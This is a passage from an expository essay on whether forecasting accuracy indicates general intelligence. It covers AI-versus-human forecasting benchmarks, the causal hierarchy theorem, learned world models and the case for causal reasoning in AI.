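| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points are 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. At −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% when the professionals said 50%. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time, so the summer result is a statistical tie. The teams could still differ slightly, because results vary so much from question to question that a small difference would be easy to miss.

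Although the teams tied, the best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the tie depends on combining only the ten best.

### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which draws half its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and similar sites. The market questions often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches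 for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covered only data questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it also has an interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

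There is a bigger problem with the market questions. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they start with a good forecast that a crowd has already made. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of over 400,000 forecasts, works out what someone would score by simply handing that price back. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfection scores 100, the figures for August 2026 were:

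| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models lack the tools that the leading systems have. Without the price, they did little better than someone who always predicts 50%. When given the price, they did worse than they would have by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after he corrected for the chance that, among so many tests, a few entries would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Because outsiders had singled out both before the analysis, he also tested them separately, and each had a small but statistically significant lead over the price.

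When a system matches superforecasters on these questions, much of what they share is the market's forecast, which the human forecasters also used. One superforecaster explained an answer by writing that the market price of 36% was about right. Copying a good forecast is sensible, and knowing when to depart from it takes skill, but a score of 76 on this index is much weaker evidence of independent judgement than it looks.

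The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

An AI system that matches the best human forecasters can still be inaccurate on questions where those humans do badly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but points out that both have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but AI did solve one.

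### FutureX

FutureX, the benchmark Musk was talking about, is a weekly test with questions drawn from 195 websites. Researchers at ByteDance, Fudan, Stanford and Princeton designed it and introduced it in *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) lists its four levels of difficulty. Multiple-choice questions with few options count for 10% of the total, and questions that need wide searching and have several right answers count for 20%. Open questions about fairly steady quantities count for 30%, and open questions about volatile ones count for 40%.

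An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, topped the table with a score of 56.0, ahead of one built on GPT-5. The score is hard to interpret by itself because the questions change every week and the most volatile ones carry the most weight. Agents on FutureX also submit answers rather than probabilities, so a barely confident agent gets the same credit as a nearly certain one. Zeng (2026) describes the goal as agents that perform like professional human analysts, which is a more modest aim than measuring intelligence.

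### SuperARC

Some researchers would rather test prediction without using real events. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) proposes a test of claims that a system has reached AGI or superintelligence. The test is based on the link between compression and prediction in algorithmic information theory, the theory behind Solomonoff's method.

In one task, three time-series models had to predict the last digit of a string of 0s and 1s. Some strings were random and others followed a hidden rule. On the strings with a rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. In other tasks, language models wrote formulas or programs to reproduce sequences of numbers. Most of the correct programs just contained the whole sequence and printed it.

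For the headline score, language models had to give a formula for each of 100 short binary strings. An answer could be wrong, or right in one of three ways. For the string 0100100, a model might copy the string out, list the positions of the 1s (second and fifth), or find a rule that generates it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues combine these as

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that give a real rule, a list of positions and a copy. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far those answers compress the strings. A model that copied everything perfectly could therefore score at most 0.01. Some of the results were:

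| System | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and the authors' own method | All real rules, fully compressed | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | All lists of positions | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 64% lists, 36% wrong | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81% lists, 19% wrong | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% real rules, 14% lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| Mistral and Qwen (earlier versions) | All copies | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | All wrong | 0.000 |

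Unlike the other rows, the top row isn't a test result. No computer can run AIXI, and the paper says its own method "would achieve perfect scores in all categories". That method runs an enormous number of very short programs in advance and records which strings they print. To handle a longer string, it cuts the string into blocks and looks each one up. This makes it very well suited to short binary strings. The method also supplies δ, the measure of compression, so the top-ranked method is also used to score the test.

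Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reply that their method is most accurate on short strings, and that the failures are too large to depend on fine differences in measurement. That is a fair defence of the lower rows, because whether a string was copied doesn't depend on how complexity is measured. It doesn't justify treating 1.000 as the score a superintelligent system would get.

The zero scores are also strange. The newest models got every string wrong, although they could easily have scored about 0.007 by repeating the string they were given. They probably tried to find a rule and made mistakes. If so, a model that tries to find the rule and fails scores lower than one that only copies. Copying is also the best possible answer when a string has no pattern.

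The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues leave these out of the headline score because they think the models had memorised many of them. The researchers also note that ChatGPT-5 did worse than ChatGPT-4.5 on SuperARC while improving on tests designed around human abilities, and conclude that SuperARC measures something distinct and arguably more fundamental. A simpler explanation is that SuperARC is a poor marker of general ability. If scores fall when models get better at most other things, a low score is weak evidence about those other things. The researchers also say they don't necessarily expect humans to do well on such tasks, yet humans are the one clear example of general intelligence.

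### What a high score shows

Accurate prediction is not sufficient for general intelligence, as Chen's weather example suggested. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts ten days of global weather in under a minute from the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier. It does this extremely well but can't do anything else. The winning method on SuperARC is also narrow, since it finds patterns in strings but can't do everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could in theory excel at SuperARC, their test, with no common sense.

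Musk could answer that he meant forecasting events of all kinds. That is a much better test of general intelligence, because the questions cover elections, wars, share prices and sport, and a system must read widely, find what is relevant and reason with numbers to answer them well. De Neufville describes an agent that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. But forecasting doesn't test whether a system can fix a program, learn an unfamiliar game or comfort a friend.

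If forecasting is a good marker of general intelligence, models that forecast better should also be better at other things, and on the whole they seem to be. The original *ForecastBench* paper found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, also tended to forecast more accurately. According to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind systems that companies have built specifically for forecasting, which suggests that most of the skill comes from the general model. One part of Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) gives all the major models the same prompt, which makes it easier to separate a model's ability from the software around it.

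This evidence is limited because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any demanding test will correlate with general ability, even if it isn't the best measure of intelligence. Chatbot Arena also measures which answers people like, which is only part of broad ability. The link between forecasting and general ability may also weaken as developers train models specifically to forecast. Lightning Rod (2026), a company that sells forecasting models, says its small model, which runs on a single graphics chip, forecasts about as well as much larger general models. If that is right, forecasting is a decent marker of general ability only in models without special forecasting training.

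A forecasting requirement for AGI would need a standard of accuracy. Most people are not good at forecasting public events. By October 2025, the public's median forecast ranked 22nd on ForecastBench, below several language models. GPT-4.5, released early that year, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. If AGI had to match superforecasters, most people would fail a test of general intelligence. If it only had to match the public, GPT-4.5 had already passed, and hardly anyone thought GPT-4.5 was AGI. A standard in between would still exclude many obviously intelligent people.

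People who are bad at forecasting elections still predict constantly. They know that a pan will be hot, that a joke will annoy their sister and that they'll miss the train if they stop for coffee. If general intelligence requires any kind of prediction, it is more likely to be this kind, which is largely about the results of one's own actions. Metaculus, ForecastBench and FutureX hardly test it, because in almost all of their questions the forecaster cannot affect the outcome.

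## Can a system predict well without knowing causes?

A system that learns only by observing can predict as accurately as its data allow and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone intervened. An example with two coins shows why.

### Two coins that usually agree

Suppose a machine tosses two coins, X and Y, thousands of times. Each comes up heads half the time, and they agree on 90% of tosses. At least three mechanisms would produce these records. X might be a fair coin, with a magnet that makes Y match X 90% of the time and land the opposite way otherwise. The magnet might instead make X match Y in the same way. Or a hidden fair coin Z might control both, with X always matching Z and Y matching it 90% of the time.

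Anyone who sees that X is heads should give Y a 90% chance of heads, whichever mechanism is the true one. The average log penalty for guessing Y is then −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.33, and no predictor can do better on these records. The mechanisms differ only when somebody turns a coin over by hand:

| Mechanism | Y heads, after seeing X heads | Y heads, after setting X to heads | X heads, after setting Y to heads |
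|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose Y causes X, but a system assumes that X causes Y. When somebody sets X to heads, the system gives Y a 90% chance of heads, although the true chance is 50%. Its predictions were excellent before anyone intervened, but its average penalty now rises to 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

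The records do narrow the answer down. X was heads on half of all tosses, and setting it to heads would have changed nothing on those. Y was heads on 90% of them, which is 45% of all tosses. For the other half, the records don't show what Y would have been if X had been set to heads. The chance of heads for Y after setting X to heads must therefore lie between 45% and 95%. More tosses would make these two limits more exact but wouldn't bring them closer together.

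### Models that agree on every experiment

Experiments can answer the causal question for these coins, but they can't answer every causal question. Suppose U is a hidden fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Y follows one of two rules. The first is Y = U, and the second is Y = X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Hidden coin U | Y = U, with X at 0 | Y = U, with X at 1 | Y = X xor U, with X at 0 | Y = X xor U, with X at 1 |
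|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose U is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is set by one of two rules, Y = U or Y = X xor U. Under both rules, Y is 1 half the time whichever value we give X. If X is normally a separate fair coin, the two rules also produce the same statistics when nobody interferes. Now suppose X was 0 and Y was 1, which means U was 1 under either rule. If X had been 1 instead, Y would have been 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses these two rules to prove that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not in general settle counterfactual questions.

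If X is a drug and Y is survival, Y = X xor U is an extreme case of the treatment that rescued some patients and killed others, with half of them in each group. If a blood test could reveal U, the difference between the two rules would matter a great deal. Under Y = X xor U, doctors could give the drug only to the patients it saves, and everyone would live. Under Y = U, the test would show who was going to die, but the drug would not help them. No experiment that measures only X and Y can tell the two rules apart, but a trial that also recorded the blood test could, because the counterfactual difference would become an ordinary difference in what the drug does to each kind of patient.

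### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that these examples are typical.

The theorem is about structural causal models, which have background variables with given probabilities, like U, and an equation for each observed variable, like Y = X xor U. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. The proof assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

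The level of intervention collapses into the level of association if every model that matches the true model on all questions of association also matches it on all questions of intervention. Someone with perfect records could then work out the result of every experiment. Similarly, the counterfactual level collapses into the level of intervention if experiments would settle every counterfactual. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which any collapse happens have measure zero. If we picked a model at random from any smooth probability distribution over the models, the chance of a collapse would be zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5.

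For association and intervention, the result holds for every model, not just almost every one. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any model, another model fits all the same records but predicts a different outcome for some intervention. If the variables are related, one can build this second model by letting a single hidden cause control all of them, as Z controls the coins.

The "almost" in "almost all models" is needed for counterfactuals because there are exceptions. If Y always copies X, experiments will show that setting X to 1 always makes Y equal 1, and setting X to 0 always makes Y equal 0. We then know what Y would have been in every case. Such models are vanishingly rare in the mathematical space of possible models, but people build many machines that work this way, including light switches and most software, so an AI system may often encounter them.

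The theorem does not rule out learning causes from records combined with assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general impossibility result. Suppose records show that rain and a sprinkler's timer are unrelated, but that wet grass is correlated with both. If wet grass caused either of them, we would expect rain and the timer to be related too, unless two influences cancelled out exactly. Someone who assumes there is no such cancellation can conclude from the records alone that wet grass causes neither.

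This trick doesn't always work. Suppose X passes its value to Z and Z passes it to Y, with a 10% chance of error at each step. The records look exactly the same if the values travel from Y to Z to X instead. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The theorem also doesn't limit a learner whose data already include interventions. It implies that answering questions at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, and a robot that has pushed things around, or a scientist with the results of a trial, has knowledge from the level of intervention. (Whether text counts as such data is a large part of the dispute about language models.) But data from interventions may not cover every intervention. For instance, setting X to heads shows whether X causes Y, but if X doesn't cause Y, one must also set Y to find out whether Y causes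 X or Z causes both.

A system that has only passive records and makes no assumptions cannot overcome this limit. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the limit is unrelated to computing power, so neither a faster computer nor more records of the same kind would help.

### Is causal knowledge just more prediction?

Some philosophers think the theorem has been oversold. In the talk *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models* (2025), Aydin Mohseni challenged the claim that Bareinboim and colleagues had proved that causal statements cannot be reduced to statements of probability. He argued that statements about interventions do reduce to probabilities, within the same kind of model. Daniel Herrmann, Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing give a fuller version in *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation* (2026). Nayebi describes their approach as reducing reasoning about interventions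 to probabilistic reasoning with an enriched set of variables.

The simplest way to enrich the coin records is to add a column that says whether X landed by itself or somebody set it. The chance that Y is heads after setting X to heads is then an ordinary conditional probability:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1, somebody set X).

On this view, a person who knows that X causes Y can predict Y under a wider range of conditions than a person who knows only that X and Y occur together, so causal knowledge is not separate from predictive knowledge.

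Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He relies on an old principle that one should take account of all one's evidence. Someone who turns X to heads learns that X is heads, but also that it has been made heads, so the background conditions are whatever they were before. Huber therefore holds the background u fixed and averages over it:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u) P(u).

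If Y causes X, the background includes Y's toss. Turning X over doesn't change that toss, so the sum is 0.5. If X causes Y, the background includes whether the magnet fails this time, which happens 10% of the time, so the sum is 0.9.

Both arguments are sound, but neither would help someone who has only the original records of X and Y, which have no column for who set X or for the background conditions. Huber says that his formula needs no causal assumption beyond sorting the variables into background variables and the rest. But in the coin example, if we knew that Y's toss was part of the background and X's was not, we would already know that X doesn't cause Y. The theorem is about what can be determined from a fixed set of variables, and the reduction adds variables, so the two are compatible.

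The remaining disagreement is about whether "somebody set X" is an ordinary fact. A follower of Pearl can say that setting something is a causal idea, so the reduction still relies on causation. A defender of the reduction can reply that a camera can record a hand turning a coin over just as it can record the coin.

That reply is convincing for interventions that people have already tried and recorded. For a new one, such as a drug nobody has taken, there are no records to condition on, so a forecaster has to assume that it will resemble some earlier cases.

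Bayesian methods make such assumptions explicit. Gradient Institute's *Causal Inference with Bayes Rule* argues that they make the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions less sharp. With the coins, someone might start by giving each of the three mechanisms a probability of one third. The chance that Y is heads after setting X to heads is then (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 63%. A million more passive tosses would not change that figure, because the tosses are equally likely under all three mechanisms. But if someone set X to heads ten times and Y came up heads nine times, the probability that X causes Y would rise from 33% to about 95%.

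If the reduction is right, a system that could predict the results of every action would already have the causal knowledge it needed for acting, so it is a mistake to ask whether AGI needs causal reasoning as well as prediction. But the system would still have to predict under conditions that its data may not cover, which is the hard part whether the task is called prediction or causal reasoning. Mohseni's claim is only about interventions, so it doesn't settle what to do about Y = U and Y = X xor U, which differ only on counterfactuals.

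### What networks learn from sequences

The coin example shows that even a perfect predictor could lack knowledge of causes. Real networks are imperfect and can score well in many ways, so researchers have studied what some of them learn.

In an early and encouraging case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello, a board game where players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023). The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it almost never predicted an illegal move.

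Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. They also edited that activity so that, according to the probe, a disc changed colour. Othello-GPT's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that Othello-GPT was using this information about the board.

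Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, and that a much simpler probe can read the board using those labels. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), however, found that the network works out the board with many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of it.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks generated was legal. To test whether the networks had learned the street map, the researchers compared routes that ended at the same junction. A network should have allowed the same onward journeys after either route, but often it did not. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, it contained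 streets that don't exist, some of which would have needed flyovers across other streets.

The flaws hardly mattered until the network had to leave its planned route. A driver who knew the streets would find another way after an unplanned turn. When the researchers forced a network trained on shortest routes to make such a turn about once every hundred steps, the share of journeys it completed legally fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

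Networks trained on random wandering through Manhattan handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games failed. Random moves may help because each one acts as a small experiment. Expert players and taxi drivers choose their moves for good reasons, so their records rarely show what happens after an unusual one.

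In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planets orbiting their suns, and it predicted the planets' future positions extremely well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found looked nothing like this, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

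One can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler did so decades before Newton by working out that planets move in ellipses. But we couldn't use Kepler's ellipses to predict what would happen if the sun suddenly doubled in mass. To predict the effects of a change like that, a system needs to know about forces, as described by Newton's law of gravitation.

The network's failure also depended on its design and training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a network that could look back over a long stretch of an orbit tended to fit an ellipse, while one that saw only the last few positions developed internal quantities that resembled Newton's forces. Training on prediction may therefore lead a network to learn the underlying law, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has. All these networks were small and trained on a single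 kind of sequence, so they are only weak evidence about what large language models know.

### Learned world models in use

A robot needs to predict the results of its own actions, so many researchers train world models that predict what comes next from the current situation and a possible action. A planning program tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one that seems to end closest to the goal.

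Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested several such models on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent must push a T-shaped block into position. Under familiar conditions, the best model, LeWorldModel, succeeded 94% of the time. Another, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12% of the time when it had to learn from existing recordings. The researchers suspect that the planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, where the model's predictions were wrong. This is a general danger of planning with a learned model, because the planner looks for actions with good predicted results, and some actions will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

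Maes and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's predictions on a given attempt was little help in guessing whether its plan had worked. They examined 256 attempts in each of four settings, ranging from the expert demonstrations used in training to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models tested. One likely reason is that an average weights every moment equally, while a plan can fail because of a single wrong prediction about when the agent will touch the block.

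In a separate test, changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 51% to 6%. The colour does not affect how the block slides, so a model that had isolated the causes of the block's movement should have handled the change. But LeWorldModel may have failed because it could no longer detect the block properly, which would be a different problem from being wrong about causes.

A world model isn't causal just because it takes actions as inputs. According to Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, a prediction of the form "if this action, then that result" can count as a prediction about an intervention if the actions in the training data were random, or if nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the result. In either case, each action must also have had some chance of being taken in each situation. Suppose a model learns from recordings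 of human drivers, who often brake because they have seen a pedestrian the camera didn't capture. The model may learn that pedestrians tend to appear after braking, and a planner using it might avoid braking to prevent pedestrians from appearing.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that when an unmeasured common cause links an action to its outcome, a world model trained only on logs will make some error in predicting the effects of interventions, no matter how many logs it has. They consider language-model agents that work with several connected services, such as payment, inventory and shipping. Logs may show that payment comes before shipment, but payment might authorise shipment, it might work through the inventory system, or a hidden trigger might set off both. Likewise, in the coin example, if Z controls both X and Y and a model treats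 X as the cause of Y, its prediction after somebody sets X will be wrong by 0.4, however many tosses it has seen.

Song and Cai get below the floor by letting agents act in each service and record the response. Their estimates of how the services are connected improve as these trials cover more cases. The resulting causal information helped most with structured software tools, whose specifications state what each action requires and affects. In dialogues and stories, agents often ignored a bare list of causes and effects unless a short prompt explained why it mattered for the decision.

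## Why do some hold that general intelligence requires causal reasoning?

Judea Pearl wrote in 2019 that machines' lack of understanding of causes was "perhaps the biggest roadblock to giving them human-level intelligence" (quoted in Vervoort and Nikolaev, *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). He had already dismissed the achievements of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as "just curve fitting" (Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, 2018). Others have reached similar conclusions by considering what it takes to choose an action or explain a mistake, how children learn, or how science advances. These arguments are independent, so one can fail without affecting the rest.

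### Choosing what to do

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, imagine a drugstore that lets a program called Charlie set its prices. Charlie finds no correlation in the records between the price of toothpaste and sales, so it recommends a higher price. A month later the store is selling less toothpaste and dental floss. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, which gave customers no reason to go elsewhere, but they left when the store raised its price alone.

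The general argument is that to choose well, an agent must prefer options with better results. The result of an option is what would happen if the agent took it, which can differ from what happened when others took it in the past. So the agent needs causal information, meaning information about what its actions would change.

The last step depends on what "causal" means. The philosopher James Woodward defended an account called interventionism in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y or its probability, provided the change affects Y only through X. The change doesn't have to be one that people could make, so the moon can cause the tides. If Woodward is right, knowing what one's actions would change is already a kind of causal knowledge, and the argument is hard to reject.

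But it establishes less than Pearl wants. Charlie could have varied the price at random for a few months and kept whichever price made the most money. The resulting list of prices and profits would have been causal information, but it would not have explained why people buy toothpaste. Pearl and Mackenzie note in *The Book of Why* that companies such as Facebook constantly run experiments like this.

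Trial and error is much less useful for actions that nobody has tried. Pearl's example is "What if we ban cigarettes?" In *The Book of Why*, a tribe planning a mammoth hunt imagines taking nine hunters instead of eight and works out how the chance of success would change. The hunters can do this without changing the rest of their mental model, including their beliefs about the wind. Pearl and Mackenzie accept that machines can manage without such a model in chess, where the rules never change. This argument is strongest for general agents, because they will often face new choices under unfamiliar rules.

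### Explanation, blame and regret

Pearl thinks an intelligent machine must be able to explain what happened, learn from its mistakes and hold others responsible. All of these involve comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. He told Quanta Magazine that we'll know robots have a sensation of free will when robot footballers start telling each other "You should have passed me the ball." Records and experiments can't always show what would have happened otherwise, so the machine needs a model to work it out.

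Pearl and Mackenzie use a firing squad to show how observing an action differs from intervening to cause it. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals soldiers A and B, who both fire. Either shot would kill the prisoner. If we see A fire, we can infer that B fired too, because both obey the captain. But if A fires on his own initiative, the prisoner dies even though B has probably not fired. To get this answer, we remove the link between the captain and A from the causal model and leave the other links in place.

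Suppose the prisoner is dead, and we want to know whether he would have lived if A had refused to shoot. We first use the death to infer that the captain gave the signal. We then cut the link from the captain to A, set A to "did not fire" and follow the remaining links. B still fires, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

Pearl explains that a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's action. The firing squad example shows that this test can fail. The prisoner would have died without A's shot, and also without B's, so by this test neither is responsible for his death, even though both shot him.

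Vervoort and Nikolaev discuss a related puzzle about backup causes. A hospital may have a generator that starts if the mains electricity fails. The lights would be on even without the mains, yet the mains is what is powering them. Many philosophers doubt that any single definition of "cause" can handle every such case. A machine that answered every counterfactual question correctly would still need another rule for assigning blame.

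It is also unclear how much general intelligence depends on counterfactual reasoning about the past. Regret helps a footballer mainly by changing what she does next time. To choose better, she needs to know whether passing works better than shooting in similar positions, and she can learn the effects of these interventions through practice. Counterfactuals matter more when there is only one case to learn from, such as a plane crash, or when the past matters for its own sake, as in a trial. If AGI must do everything people can do, including serving on a jury, then counterfactual reasoning is necessary by definition. It is harder to show that a system would need it just to act well in future.

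### Coping with new conditions

In Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, Pearl suggested that a self-driving car that could reason about causes might adapt instantly to a situation for which it had no data. Robustness is also central to the computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf's case for causal methods. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), he wrote that the idea of using causal modelling to make models more robust was entering the mainstream of machine learning. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes some of AI's hard open problems as "intrinsically related to causality".

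This argument assumes that an intelligent system must handle changing conditions, and that a change usually affects only some of the mechanisms involved. A system that has learned each mechanism separately can keep using the ones that haven't changed, while a system that has learned only the overall correlations may have to learn from scratch.

Take the hospital where doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients and the same drug, but its doctors treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, perhaps because they think the drug is too risky for the very ill. The death rates would be:

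| Patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 40% | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 60% | 60% |
| Mild, treated | 5% | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 10% | 10% |
| All treated | 33% | 12% |
| All untreated | 20% | 50% |

We can write the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and death as

P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(death | severity, treatment).

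Only the middle factor differs between the hospitals, so a system that had learned the three factors separately would need to relearn only that one. If it had learned only that treated patients die more often, it would wrongly expect the same at the second hospital, where they die less often.

Pearl concludes that robustness requires a causal model, because one can't tell from associations alone which mechanisms a change has affected. But a system that predicted death from both severity and treatment would do equally well in both hospitals, even if it didn't represent severity as a cause of death. It could find stable patterns like this by checking which ones hold across records from many hospitals. Some stable patterns aren't causal, as when a rash is a good sign of measles in every hospital but doesn't cause the disease.

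Mechanisms can change too. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, death rates among treated patients will rise, and a system that relied on the old rates would be wrong however accurately it had learned them. Transfer therefore requires sensitivity to what has changed and what has stayed the same. A causal model is a very good way to track this, but these examples don't show that it is the only way.

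### How children learn

In an interview with Sandusky (2024) in *Racing for Cause*, Berkeley developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that any genuinely intelligent system has to learn about causes from patterns in the world, and that children seem to be the best at it. *Explanation as orgasm and the drive for causal knowledge* (Gopnik, 2000) proposed that evolution gave humans a system for building "causal maps" of the world. It suggested that the pleasure of finding an explanation encourages us to build these maps, much as orgasm encourages reproduction.

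Her best-known experiments use a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. In a version that David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik published in 2004, three- and four-year-olds saw two blocks, A and B, set off the detector together. An experimenter then put A on the detector by itself. In one condition A set it off, and in the other it didn't. The children had to say whether each block was a blicket.

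B's own history was the same in both conditions. It had been on the machine only alongside A, and the machine had played every time. A learner that just counted how often B went with music would therefore give the same answer in both. Someone reasoning about causes would not, as these probabilities show:

| Evidence so far | Chance that B is a blicket, if 1 block in 6 is | Chance that B is a blicket, if 5 blocks in 6 are |
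|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 83% |
| A and B together set off the machine | 55% | 86% |
| Then A sets it off alone | 17% | 83% |
| Then A fails to set it off alone | 100% | 100% |

Four-year-olds broadly followed this pattern. They called B a blicket when A had failed alone, but usually not when A had worked alone. In another experiment, they were more likely to call B a blicket if most of the other blocks they had seen were blickets. Three-year-olds did not make this inference.

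Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman drew on research like this in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that machines need causal models of the world, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, a neural network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester did after about two hours of practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score.

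But the tester had already spent years learning about objects, jumping and other games. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Sandusky also interviewed, thinks robots need so much data because they lack the knowledge that humans are born with. The gap in practice time is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge helps, but weaker evidence about what form that knowledge must take. In 2007, James McClelland and Richard Thompson showed that a neural network with no mechanism specialised for causal reasoning could make several of the inferences that four-year-olds make about blickets.

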